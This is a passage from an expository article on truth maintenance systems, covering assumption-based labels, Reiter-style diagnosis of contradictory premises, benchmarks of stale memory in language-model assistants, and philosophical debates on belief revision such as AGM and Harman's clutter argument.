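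De Kleer did not expect such growth to be common. He thought his system was practical with a thousand premises, although these have 2^1000 subsets, because most subsets never need attention. He also thought it took some cleverness to construct a problem that forces the system to consider all of them. That is fair for problems that involve every subset, but an ordinary piece of careful work can have twenty steps with two sources each, which gives about a million environments, already too many.

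In *Abductive and Default Reasoning* (1990), Selman and Levesque showed that the difficulty remains even when the system does not have to write out such long answers. It is NP-hard to decide whether any explanation of an entry includes a particular hypothesis, and also to produce even one explanation in terms of a given set of premises. They concluded that listing all explanations "probably cannot be improved upon".

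The result matters most for a store with many contradictions. Without nogoods, a program can easily find one environment for an entry by accepting every premise, then removing them one at a time and putting back any whose removal turns the entry OUT. For E, it removes A and H but has to put back B, F and M, so the environment is {B, F, M}. This takes one relabelling for each premise. With nogoods, the program cannot begin by accepting every premise, and it may have to search for a compatible set.

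Wotawa's slides show how hard that search can be by translating a standard network problem into a store. Each point of the network becomes a premise, and each pair of points with no line between them becomes a nogood. Finding a large set of premises that a reader could accept together is then the same as finding a large group of points that are all joined to one another, which is an NP-complete problem.

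### Keeping labels short

One remedy is to compute labels only for contexts of interest, which Wotawa calls focusing. The system can keep only environments within a chosen set of premises, or only those on a fixed list. In the twenty-step example, a focus with one source for each step leaves a single environment, and adding the second source for three of the steps raises that to eight. If a reader accepts a premise outside the focus, the system must compute more of the label before it can answer.

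De Kleer suggested that the system could update a label only when someone asks about the entry. He had not tried this, and he warned that the system would still have to keep the contradiction's label up to date, or it would miss nogoods. Most entries in a large shared store will probably have few readers, so waiting could avoid much of the updating.

*CATMS* (DeCoste and Collins, 1991) shortens labels without giving up any contexts. The system can treat a derived entry as if it were a premise. If it does this with C, C's label becomes {C}, D's becomes {C, M} and E's becomes {C, M, F}. A separate table records that {A} implies C and that {B} implies C. To check whether E holds for the operator, who accepts {B, F, H, M}, the system first expands this set to {B, C, F, H, M}, because the table records that B implies C. The expanded set contains {C, M, F}, so E holds.

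In the twenty-step example, treating every step this way reduces the conclusion's label from 1,048,576 environments to one, which lists the twenty steps. The table holds 40 short implications, which the system has to consult for each query before it can test the label. DeCoste and Collins's program applies the method automatically whenever an update would have to form more than about 50 combinations. A system that treated every entry this way would do no work on labels, but it would have to work through the justifications for each new set of premises, much as a justification-based system does.

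They tested the method on the Qualitative Process Engine, a program that reasons about physical systems in qualitative terms and that originally ran on de Kleer's system:

| | Two containers, compressed | Two containers, de Kleer | Linkage, compressed | Linkage, de Kleer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 135 | 188 | 810 | 4,270 |
| Average label size | 1.15 | 1.73 | 1.46 | 9.91 |
| Running time (seconds) | 33.5 | 36.4 | 244.4 | 479.9 |

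On the small problem, liquid flowing between two containers, compression saved about 8% of the running time. On a mechanical linkage, it halved the time and left about a fifth as many environments. DeCoste and Collins expected further gains because they had not yet adopted many of de Kleer's programming shortcuts. But they tested only two problems for one program, which is weak evidence about other uses, and the labels averaged fewer than ten environments, far from the million in the twenty-step example. They also warn that compression does not help when a program itself needs the full labels or queries an exponential number of different premise sets.

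### Probabilities from labels

A label lists the combinations of premises that would support an entry, so a program can use it to calculate the probability that the entry has support. Suppose tables S and T are independent and each is reliable with probability 0.9. C loses its support only if both are unreliable, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so C has support with probability 0.99.

Suppose instead that both tables copied the figure from one handbook, which is reliable with probability 0.9. The store should then contain the handbook's figure as a premise Z, with A and B derived from it. A and B both get the label {Z}, and so does C, because both routes to it lead to the same environment. If nobody made a copying mistake, the probability of C is 0.90, the same as it would be with only one table. But if the copying isn't recorded, the program will calculate 0.99, so a store needs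 to record where its premises came from before anyone trusts such probabilities.

The environments of an entry usually overlap, so a program cannot just add their probabilities. If the margin M is right with probability 0.95, then {A, M} and {B, M} each have probability 0.855, and their sum is 1.71. The program has to subtract the probability that all three premises hold, 0.7695, which leaves 0.9405. This correction takes much more computation as the number of environments grows, and a label of 20 environments can require more than a million terms.

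Labels prevent a common mistake in the other direction. Suppose ten entries, each with a confidence of 0.9, rest only on table S, and a new conclusion needs all ten. The conclusion's label is just {A}, so its confidence is 0.90. Without the label, a reader might multiply the ten confidences and get 0.35. A reader with a short context could not work out the right figure from the ten entries alone.

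The inferences can be uncertain too. Suppose each step in the alloy store is sound with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and M and F are certain. Each table then supports C with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and at least one of them supports C with probability 0.979. E depends on two further steps, which lower its probability to 0.88. If the steps were certain, E would have probability 0.99, so most of the doubt about E comes from the reasoning, not the tables.

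A second source for each step makes the twenty-step conclusion much more likely to have support. If each source is independently reliable with probability 0.9, the conclusion has support with probability 0.9^20, or about 0.12, with one source per step, and 0.99^20, or about 0.82, with two. The second sources also produce a million environments, but a program can calculate the 0.82 from the justifications without writing out the label, because the steps share no premises. When steps do share premises, the program needs to account for the overlap.

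If nobody knows whether the two tables are independent, the probability that at least one is reliable is between 0.90 and 1. Wotawa describes a more cautious calculation that uses possibilistic logic, in which an argument is as strong as its weakest member and an entry is at least as strong as its best argument. This calculation is cautious about corroboration, since it gives 0.9 for C whether or not one table copied the other. It is not cautious about long arguments, since it also gives 0.9 for the twenty-step conclusion when each step has only one source, where multiplying independent probabilities gives 0.12.

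All these figures measure support, so a low one is no reason to think an entry false.

### Choosing between the two designs

Forbus and de Kleer base their advice on when a system does its computation. A justification-based system recomputes each time someone changes the premises, while an assumption-based system does the work in advance, when it computes the labels. If changes are rare, the justification-based system is more efficient. De Kleer adds that conventional systems suit a search for one solution, while his assumption-based system suits a search for all of them. Reiter and de Kleer treat the choice as one between storing what the reasoner sends and storing what follows from it. Storing only what the reasoner sends makes updates fast and queries slow, so it suits a program that adds many entries but rarely asks for an entry's minimal supports.

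The justification-based design suits a shared store of model-written entries, which usually has one accepted set of premises, a steady stream of additions and an occasional correction. Relabelling takes very little time next to a language model's reading and writing, so the old objection that switching is slow matters much less. The same design can serve readers with different premises by keeping a separate labelling for each. One bit per entry is enough to record IN or OUT, so labelling 100,000 entries for each of a thousand readers would take about 12.5 megabytes in total.

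Labels are worth maintaining when people ask about many combinations of premises that nobody could list beforehand. A store with 10,000 premises has about 50 million pairs, so if a relabelling takes a tenth of a second, testing which beliefs would lose support without each pair would take 58 days. A program can instead read the answer for a particular entry from its label, provided the label is a manageable size. Labels also help with comparing rival premises side by side, and with calculating probabilities when the same source supports a conclusion by several routes.

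A store can use both designs, since both start from the same justifications. It can mark every entry IN or OUT and compute full labels only for a few, such as the approvals a furnace operator relies on. It should keep the justifications after computing the labels, because E's label, {A, M, F}, shows which premises E needs but not the steps in between, such as subtracting 140 from 640.

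## Which premise is to blame when entries contradict each other?

Neither design can find a mistake in a table. A truth maintenance system checks only that an entry has support, and a false premise supports an entry just as a true one does. Suppose alloy K really melts at 600 °C and both tables are 40 degrees too high. C, D and E stay IN. Program 3 peaks at 480 °C, so the loads come out of the furnace intact and no recorded result contradicts the tables. The error shows up only when someone relies on C, holds a part at 610 °C, and the part melts.

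The successful runs did not show that the tables were correct. De Kleer and Williams (1987) reason similarly in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, which describes a program that finds faults in circuits. They draw no conclusion about the components involved when two ways of calculating a value agree, because a faulty component may still give the right output for those inputs.

Something outside the system, such as a measurement, an accident, or a reader who notices that two entries cannot both be true, has to reveal the error. The records can then narrow down which premises could be responsible.

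### From a contradiction back to its premises

After running program 3, the operator opens the furnace and finds that alloy K has melted. A reader records this as entry O and marks that E and O cannot both be true. For now, we assume that O is certain.

Doyle's system uses dependency-directed backtracking, as EL did. It follows the recorded justifications from the contradiction down to the premises beneath it and ignores everything else. A simpler program would undo changes one at a time, starting with the most recent, until the contradiction went away, but in a shared store the most recent change is probably an unrelated note about another alloy. If E's current support runs through table S, Doyle's system arrives at A, M and F. It records these three premises as a nogood, meaning that they are inconsistent together. The nogood holds whether or not anyone currently accepts the premises, so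 later reasoners don't have to run into the same contradiction to discover the inconsistency.

The nogood shows that at least one of A, M and F is false, but not which one. If the firm guesses that table S is at fault and retracts A, E becomes IN again through table T and the contradiction returns. Tracing the justifications again gives a second nogood, {B, M, F}. An assumption-based system finds both nogoods at once, because they are the two environments in E's label. Recording them empties that label, which withdraws the unsafe approval before anyone knows the cause.

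### The smallest sets of culprits

Raymond Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987) gives the general theory of this problem. It starts with a description of a system, a list of its components, and an observation that is inconsistent with all of them working. A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observation. In the alloy store, the premises correspond to the components and the nogoods to the conflict sets.

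Blaming every component would always remove the inconsistency, so Reiter applies a principle of parsimony and defines a diagnosis as a minimal set of components whose failure would account for the observation. He proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict set, and it is minimal if removing any component would break this property.

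M and F each belong to both nogoods, so {M} and {F} are minimal hitting sets. A belongs only to the first nogood and B only to the second, so an error in only one table cannot explain the accident, but errors in both can. {A, B} is therefore the only other minimal hitting set. Either the margin is too small, the furnace runs hotter than its program states, or both tables are wrong.

Reiter's algorithm finds the minimal hitting sets by growing a tree, and it needs only one conflict set at a time. In his theory, a theorem prover supplies them. In a store that marks entries IN and OUT, relabelling can do the same job:

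1. Take one nogood, {A, M, F}, and start a branch for each member.
2. On each branch, retract that premise and relabel. Without M, E goes OUT, so {M} is a culprit. The same happens with F.
3. Without A, E is still IN. Read the nogood {B, M, F} from its new support, dropping any premise that the support does not need, and start a branch for each of its members.
4. Retract A and B together. E goes OUT, so {A, B} is a culprit. Skip A with M and A with F, because M and F are each enough alone.

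This takes four relabellings and no assumption-based labels. The order of examination matters for larger problems, because each further contradiction between two otherwise uninvolved premises doubles the number of minimal sets. Reiter's procedure examines small sets first, so the firm can stop once the sets are so large that it considers them too unlikely to pursue.

De Kleer and Williams arrived at the same characterisation independently and built their program on de Kleer's assumption-based system. They tested it on a circuit of three multipliers and two adders, which has 2^5 = 32 possible sets of faulty parts. Both outputs should read 12, but the first reads 10, so at least one of the three parts that feed it must be faulty. Working backwards from the 10 through four of the parts gives a predicted value of 10 for the second output as well. The second output actually reads 12, so those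 four parts cannot all be working either. This leaves four minimal explanations, two of which are single faulty parts and two of which are pairs.

Minimal sets do not always describe every possible explanation. De Kleer (1992), in *Characterizing diagnoses and systems*, points out that adding a fault to a diagnosis may produce a set that is no longer a diagnosis. In the furnace example, an inadequate margin might explain the melted alloy, but not if the furnace also runs 200 degrees too cool. So once a store contains entries on how particular premises go wrong, a program has to check larger sets too.

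### Which culprit is likeliest?

To rank the culprits, the firm needs a rate at which each kind of premise turns out wrong. Suppose these rates are 0.1 for each table, 0.01 for M and 0.05 for F, and that faults occur independently. The probability that F is wrong and everything else is right is 0.05 × 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.0401. The same calculation gives 0.0094 for the two tables and 0.0077 for M. If one of these three explanations is correct, and each makes the accident equally likely, dividing by their sum gives the shares in the middle column:

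| Culprit | Tables independent | Tables copied from one source |
|---|---|---|
| F, the furnace's peak temperature | 70% | 30% |
| Both tables, or their common source | 16% | 64% |
| M, the margin | 13% | 6% |

The tables are more likely to be to blame than the margin, even though both tables would have to be wrong. Earlier diagnostic programs assumed a single fault, so they considered only the premises that appear in every nogood. Here, that would have meant M and F but not the tables. Including larger combinations, such as F and A both being wrong, changes little. The probability that F is wrong, alone or with other faults, is 73%.

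In the right-hand column, both tables copied their figure from one handbook with a fault rate of 0.1. A single fault in the handbook could now explain both wrong tables, so the handbook becomes the most likely source of the error. If the store's writers had not recorded the copying, the firm would inspect the furnace instead.

The observation O could also be wrong, for example if the operator had loaded a different alloy. If one report in fifty is mistaken and the tables are again assumed independent, O's share of the blame is 21% and F's falls to 55%.

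The list should also include the inferences, each represented by de Kleer's extra premise. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of being unsound. The step from C and M to D and the step from D and F to E then each get 27% of the probability, the same as F. Another 14% goes to combinations that break both routes from the tables, and only 5% to M. A store that records premises but assumes every inference is sound would leave out more than half of the probability.

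### Choosing the next test

De Kleer and Williams choose the next measurement by how much uncertainty it should remove. They measure uncertainty as entropy, the sum of −p log p over the remaining explanations, where p is the probability of each. Entropy is zero when one explanation is certain and largest when all are equally likely. For each possible measurement, their program calculates the probability of each result and the entropy that would remain after it, then picks the measurement with the lowest expected entropy. The program looks only one step ahead because planning whole sequences of measurements would take too much computation.

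The three explanations in the middle column of the table have an entropy of 1.18 bits. On average, measuring the furnace's true peak would leave 0.30 bits, melting a sample of alloy K would leave 0.53, and checking the margin would leave 0.61. So the firm should start with the furnace. That test has a 70% chance of identifying the right explanation, and if it doesn't, one more test will show whether the tables or the margin is at fault. The firm would therefore need 1.3 tests on average, compared with 1.84 if it started with the sample.

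If the tables share a source, the sample becomes the better first test. It would leave 0.23 bits, against 0.29 for the furnace.

These calculations assume that all tests take equal effort, as de Kleer and Williams do at this point in their method. In a store of model-written entries, the easiest test is often to reread a step. A fresh reader can check D against C and M by reading three short entries, whereas measuring the furnace may stop production for a day. If the inferences are as suspect as F, the firm should reread them first.

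### The premises nobody recorded

Philosophers of science described this problem long before anyone wrote a program to handle it. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment can never refute a single hypothesis, only a group of them. The philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that a person can keep any statement by giving up enough others. Someone who wanted to defend program 3, for example, could keep every premise in the store by rejecting O. Hitting sets show what else must be rejected after each such choice. If O is accepted, keeping both M and F requires rejecting both tables.

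However, Duhem's group of hypotheses is larger than any nogood, because a nogood contains only recorded premises. E also depends on the furnace door having been shut and on the last delivery having been alloy K. If the supplier sent the wrong alloy, the method will still assign F 70% of the blame, because the false premise is not in the nogood. The firm would discover this only after testing the furnace, the tables and the margin and finding no fault in them. It should then look for an unrecorded premise.

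### Contradictions that no reader notices

In the cases so far, someone has already marked the contradiction. In a store written in ordinary language, a reader can do that only if the conflicting entries are in the same context. A store of 100,000 entries contains about five billion pairs, and a reader who opens five entries compares only ten of them. Searching by topic helps when the two entries use similar words, but a later entry can undermine an earlier one without mentioning its subject.

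Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call this an implicit conflict. In their example, a user tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day, and months later says that they broke a leg playing basketball. The second message does not mention cycling, but the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes. Their benchmark has two types of implicit conflict. In Type I, both messages concern the same attribute, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a flat in Portland. In Type II, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another, as in the cycling example.

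They built 400 scenarios and hid each pair of messages in up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated conversation. Each scenario has three probes. The first asks directly whether the old belief still holds. The second presupposes it, for example by requesting a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third makes a practical request, such as a commute plan for the week, that mentions neither message. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Type I and then Type II:

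| System | Direct question | False presupposition | Practical request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

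Developers have released stronger models since then, so these scores are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. The differences between columns are more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always recognised a Type I change when asked about it directly, but it accepted the outdated belief in 70% of the questions that took that belief for granted. Most readers of a shared store have a task that assumes some entry is true, and few ask whether it still is.

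Larger models do not always handle conflicting entries better. Qwen3.5-27B scored about twice as high as the 9B version, but *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), which builds on this benchmark, reports an effect in stale-memory tests that reverses with model size. It also cites earlier work in which larger models were sometimes more susceptible to conflicting evidence.

Retrieving the old entry when a new one contradicts it is necessary but not enough. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a memory framework running on GPT-4o-mini. When the new message arrived, LightMem had the old entry among its top three search results in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those old entries for an update. The rest stayed in memory alongside the new ones. On questions with a false presupposition, LightMem failed 99% of the time even when it had retrieved the new evidence.

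The prototype CUPMEM settles conflicts when a message arrives. It searches the parts of the user's profile that the change could affect, and a model marks each old entry as one to keep, retire, replace or treat as unresolved. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, although the same team designed both the benchmark and CUPMEM. CUPMEM helped much less with practical requests, where it scored below Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

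Some of the benchmark's conflicts are also debatable. In one Type II example, a user who is used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The benchmark counts this as showing that the user has left Portland, but the user might be on holiday. The cautious approach would be to mark the old entry as doubtful and ask the user.

### Detection and propagation are separate jobs

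Links between entries would not have revealed that the broken leg conflicted with the entry about cycling. That entry rests on what the user said, and the user did say it. But it also assumes that the user is able to cycle, and this unstated premise failed. If the writer had recorded the premise, a reader would only have had to notice that a broken leg contradicts it, and the system could then have withdrawn every plan that depended on it. Nobody can list all such premises in advance, so some reader has to find each new conflict by understanding the entries.

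*PACMI* splits the work between a language model and a program. The model compares new evidence with older entries and classifies each relation, for instance as an update, a contradiction or no relation. It looks only for entries that the evidence affects directly, and the program follows links to find the entries that depend on them. On the project's 300 test questions, switching off the link-following raised the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11, a difference that was not statistically significant. Human annotators had supplied the links, so the test doesn't show whether a model could have recorded them.

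*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on detecting conflicts. In its scenario, an agent leaves a team, keeps its memories, and returns after its colleagues have changed the plan. Its stored itinerary may recommend an 8:00 pickup from a hotel that the team has since replaced. For explicit replacements, TRACE follows the recorded link from the old booking to the new one. For implicit ones, a scan proposes every later event that might affect an old memory, and a verifier then checks the original text of each pair to determine whether the old memory can still be treated as current. The verifier can reject the scan's false alarms but cannot recover a conflict that the scan misses.

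On the 200 Type II scenarios from STALE, with Qwen3.5-122B as the model, the scan proposed 5,610 pairs and the verifier accepted 385, or about 28 proposed and 2 accepted per scenario. TRACE's overall accuracy was 52.3%, against 30.0% for the best of the five simpler policies that Xiong and colleagues ran in the same setting. The gain was 18.5 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 27.5 with a DeepSeek model. Removing the detection of implicit conflicts lowered accuracy by 25.8 points, more than removing any other component. TRACE gave no consistent benefit on the Memora benchmark, where the conversations stated replacements outright.

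The more accurate methods use more tokens. On a subset of 60 scenarios, TRACE scored 58.9% with about 500,000 tokens per scenario, 2.3 times as many as the simpler methods used. CUPMEM scored 80.6% with about two million. Both check old memories against new events, so the work grows with the number of each. TRACE's accuracy on the subset fell from 73.3% for agents that left early in the conversation to 43.3% for those that left late. The likelier cause seems to be that agents that left late had more memories to check, although each group had only 20 scenarios. Xiong and colleagues attribute the fall to longer absences, but under their definition these agents were away for a shorter time.

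A newer entry is not always the correct one, so a detector also has to decide which side of a conflict to reject. Xiong and colleagues tested this with an agent that leaves its team with a correct answer in memory. In half the conditions, its teammates then promote a wrong answer to the same question. In the other half, the question changes, which makes the old answer obsolete. TRACE kept the valid answer in 92.6% to 98.3% of cases, depending on the model, and excluded the invalid one in at least 98.4%. Reloading all the old memories failed whenever the question had changed, and starting with an empty memory discarded every answer that was still valid. The test may favor TRACE, because when the question changed, it counted only episodes in which at least three of the four teammates had found the right answer.

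TRACE can also miss a conflict even when it retrieves both entries. In one scenario, a user liked familiar places and predictable outings, and later described wandering through unknown neighbourhoods without a plan. The system retrieved both descriptions, but the verifier never confirmed a conflict. When asked about a six-hour guided tour on a fixed schedule, the agent still based its advice on the old preference. Even if every link in that store had been correct, no withdrawal would have followed, because nobody had marked the first description as out of date.

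## Should a belief go when its recorded reason fails?

When the firm retracts table S, the store stops serving G, the claim that alloy K can replace alloy L. Nobody has found anything wrong with G itself. The workshop may have swapped the two alloys for months without trouble. C and H are both still IN, and a reader who combined them would also conclude G. The program withdraws G only because nobody has recorded another reason for it. Philosophers disagree about whether someone in this position should stop believing G.

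On the foundations view, people should hold a belief only while they have a good reason for it. Their reasons must lead back to basic beliefs without running in a circle, and when the last good reason for a belief fails, they should give the belief up. On the coherence view, it does not matter how people came by a belief. They may keep it while it fits with their other beliefs, and when something has to change, they should change as little as possible. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) explains the motive for the coherence view. Beliefs should be consistent because inconsistent beliefs describe no possible world, and people should not discard information needlessly because it takes effort to acquire. Critics of the foundations view treat Doyle's own system as its prime example.

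### The clutter argument

The philosopher Gilbert Harman, in *Change in View* (1986), argued for the coherence view from the limits of human memory. Feldman (1989) reviewed the book, and his summary gives the steps:

1. The foundations view requires people to keep track of their original justifications and to abandon any belief that no longer has an adequate one.
2. People generally cannot remember their justifications.
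3. They should not try to, because this would clutter their minds with information they do not need.
4. The foundations view therefore implies that people should abandon most of their beliefs, which is implausible.
5. People should instead abandon a belief only when they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good.

The clutter in step 3 would be considerable. Harman mentions "an incredible number of mostly perceptual original premises" and all the intermediate steps between them and the belief.

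Feldman objects to step 1 because people who have forgotten their original reason for a belief often have a new one. He could not say how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected him on this one. Such a reason takes up little memory because it covers many beliefs. But it does not cover every belief. If Feldman believed that next Sunday would be sunny, with no forecast and no record of being right about such things, he would have no justification, even without particular grounds for doubt.

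Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, disputes the claim that the coherence view is easier to follow. He calls a task hard in practice if a bigger and faster computer would make it manageable, and hard in principle if no such computer would. Keeping track of reasons is hard for people only in practice, since a program can follow pointers from a deleted belief to the beliefs it supported. Judging coherence is probably hard in principle. If coherent beliefs support one another, measuring coherence means working out how reliably one belief supports another through all the paths between them combined, when any link may fail. Nobody knows an efficient general method for this. Millgram's conclusion is tentative because Harman never defined coherence exactly, and Millgram grants that a good approximation is difficult to rule out.

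Millgram also argues that the clutter argument would fail even if its premises were true, because the fact that one method is too hard for people doesn't make an easier one rational. He thinks that asking which method is feasible makes sense for someone designing hardware, but not for a person, who is the hardware. A firm that sets up a shared store is in the designer's position because it can decide whether to record reasons. For the firm, the clutter argument becomes an argument about the resources needed to record them.

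### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Step 2 has experimental support. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard (1975) showed people 25 pairs of suicide notes and asked them to pick the genuine note in each pair. The experimenters told some participants that they had got 24 right and others that they had got 10 right, then revealed that the scores were invented. Participants given high scores still rated their own ability higher than those given low scores did. A fuller debriefing, which described how impressions survive this kind of correction, removed most of the difference.

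Psychologists have found a similar pattern, which they call the continued influence effect, when they correct a fact in a story. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. People read in one report that a closet held paint and gas cylinders, and in a later correction that the closet was empty. Readers who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, but less so if the reports offered arson as another cause. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that, on average, misinformation still had a slight influence after correction, a correlation of about 0.05.

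Harman concludes from experiments on lost evidence that people do not record which beliefs support which, so they cannot tell when new evidence undermines a belief. That may be a correct description, but it only weakly supports a theory of how people ought to reason. By step 5 of Harman's argument, participants who realise that their confidence came from an invented score should give up that confidence. Doyle concedes that his system is a poor model of human belief revision, but replies that he wanted a useful program and that people might prefer one that reasons differently from them if they do better with it.

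The experiments also suggest a danger in relying on coherence. One explanation for the first result is that participants thought of reasons for their score, such as a talent for reading people, and kept believing those reasons after the score was discredited. The same could happen in the alloy store if a reader explains C by writing that alloy K melts at 640 °C because it contains little silicon. After both tables are withdrawn, the explanation still appears to support the figure. Harman treats explanation as the main connection that makes beliefs coherent, so the reader's note raises the coherence of a figure that has lost all its evidence. The more readers explain a false entry and build on it, the better it fits with the other entries. A truth maintenance system avoids this as long as the reader records that the note rests on C, because the system then can't count the note as support for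 C.

### Changing beliefs as little as possible

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a formal theory of minimal change in 1985, known as AGM after their initials. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that contains all its own logical consequences. No real person has such a set, since it is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* gives the philosopher Isaac Levi's interpretation, in which K contains everything a person is committed to believing, whether or not they have worked it out.

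AGM has three operations. Expansion, K+p, adds a sentence p and everything that then follows logically. Contraction, K÷p, removes p. Revision adds p and removes enough other sentences to keep the set consistent, which amounts to contracting by the negation of p and then expanding by p.

Contraction is the difficult operation, because other beliefs may imply p and there are usually several ways to stop them from doing so. AGM does not pick one. It lists six basic conditions, called postulates, that any rational contraction must meet. Three of them matter most here:

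- Success: p does not follow from K÷p, unless p is a logical truth.
- Inclusion: K÷p contains nothing that was not already in K.
- Recovery: K ⊆ (K÷p)+p, so removing p and then adding it back restores every original belief.

Recovery protects against needless losses. Someone who stops believing she has a dollar in her pocket and then finds the dollar seems to return to her previous beliefs.

In other cases, recovery gives the wrong answer. In the encyclopedia's example, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then reveals that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any child. Later, a reliable source reports that she did have a child. The reader should accept this without returning to the novel's claims about a son and a daughter, but recovery brings back both beliefs.

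The cause is a belief that the reader never thought about. Anyone who believes that Cleopatra had a son is also committed to the sentence "If Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". This sentence does not imply that she had a child, so a contraction that satisfies recovery keeps it. When the reader again comes to believe that she had a child, the sentence implies that she had a son, and a similar one implies that she had a daughter. The novel was the only support for either sentence.

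A truth maintenance system handles this case correctly. The entries about the son and the daughter both depend on the premise that the book is a work of history, and either one justifies "Cleopatra had a child". Retracting the premise labels all three OUT. The reliable source then gives "Cleopatra had a child" a new justification, so only that entry comes back IN. If the friend was mistaken and the book is history, restoring the premise restores all three entries, and this is the case where recovery is reasonable.

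Logicians can avoid the problem by applying changes to a belief base, a set of sentences that a person holds independently of one another. The base excludes the consequences of those sentences, so a derived belief disappears automatically when it loses its support in the base. The recovery postulate does not hold for belief bases.

Belief bases also distinguish between people who hold the same conclusions but would revise them differently given new information, which a store of conclusions alone could not do. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and, separately, that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Both expect her to vote for it. If they learn that the party will not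 support the subsidy, Abe will still expect her to vote for it, but Bob will expect her not to.

One method for contracting a belief base resembles the search for culprits after the furnace accident. It removes at least one sentence from every kernel, which is a minimal set of basic sentences that implies the unwanted one. The kernels of E are its two environments, so the minimal sets of sentences that can be removed to give up E are the minimal hitting sets from that search.

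The Cleopatra example is not a fair objection to the coherence view in general. According to the encyclopedia, AGM's belief sets should not be equated with coherentism. People who believe that Paris is the capital of France are also committed to "Either Paris or Rome is the capital of France", but few coherentists would count this as further support for the first belief. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) proves that four theses commonly associated with coherentism are incompatible with representing beliefs as a logically closed set, and suggests that only coherence among non-derived beliefs matters for justification.

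### Ranking beliefs instead of recording reasons

Gärdenfors proposed choosing between possible contractions by ranking sentences according to their epistemic entrenchment, meaning how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. A law of nature ranks above a single observation because it explains more. In *The dynamics of belief systems* (1990), he used this idea to argue for the coherence view. He judged that the burden of tracking the sources of beliefs far outweighs the benefit, since people rarely have to withdraw a justification and the vast majority of their beliefs stay justified. He also argued that a ranking can largely replace recorded reasons.

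In his example, someone believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat. If they stop believing that it is raining, the ranking determines whether they should still believe that Oscar is wearing his hat. They should give up that belief if "Oscar wears his hat only if it rains" ranks above "Either it is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat". In that case, the rain was their reason for believing that he was wearing it, and the ranking reflects this without any record of an inference.

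Doyle replies that Gärdenfors never calculated how much computation is needed. When all out-lists are empty, updating beliefs from recorded reasons takes time that grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. Using a fixed ranking can take exponential time, no better than the worst case for reasons with out-lists. The ranking would also have to change as often as the reasons it replaces. Doyle couldn't calculate exactly how much computation these changes take, but he argues that if a ranking contains everything the reasons do, updating it should take roughly as much as updating the reasons.

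He also doubts that a ranking contains everything. Gärdenfors considers a definition on which one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first means giving up the second. This works for Oscar's hat but not for entry C, which has support from two tables. Giving up either table does not mean giving up C, so by this definition C has no reasons, although it has two. A ranking also places everything a person does not believe together at the bottom, so it cannot record the justification of an entry that is currently OUT. A truth maintenance system keeps that justification so that it can restore the entry later.

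People who add to a store would also find it easier to supply reasons than rankings. A reader who has just compared two melting points knows which entries they used, but cannot rank the result among a hundred thousand entries they have never seen. Doyle notes that common guidelines for ranking beliefs, such as preferring the more specific, the more probable or the more authoritative, are often incomplete and sometimes conflict. Combining them into one order resembles combining votes, and Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting shows that no good general method exists.

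Minimal change is also a poor way to decide which belief is to blame. Shapiro reads AGM as advising a system to retract the culprit whose removal takes the fewest other entries with it, although he knew of no system that did this. After the furnace accident, retracting F would remove only E, retracting M would remove D and E, and retracting both tables would remove C, D, E and G. A system following this rule would therefore blame the furnace, even when the tables share a source that is the likelier culprit. The more entries readers derive from a corrupt table, the less likely the system is to retract it.

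### How far apart the two views are

Doyle agrees with Harman only in part. The foundations view requires people to give up a belief when they no longer have a specific reason for it, so in that sense it rejects Harman's principle that beliefs should persist by default. But Doyle thinks the criticism relies on too narrow an idea of a reason, and that the two views differ less than they seem to. If nothing has yet suggested that a belief is false, that can count as a reason to keep it, so a system built on recorded reasons can follow Harman's principle too. Someone can give each entry a justification whose in-list is empty and whose out-list contains only the entry "This has been directly challenged". The original entry then stays IN until somebody challenges it.

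In the alloy store, a justification of this kind would keep G IN after the firm retracted table S. The remaining disagreement is about what counts as a challenge. The store follows the foundations view if it marks G as challenged whenever G's other justifications fail, and the coherence view if it does so only when someone objects to G itself.

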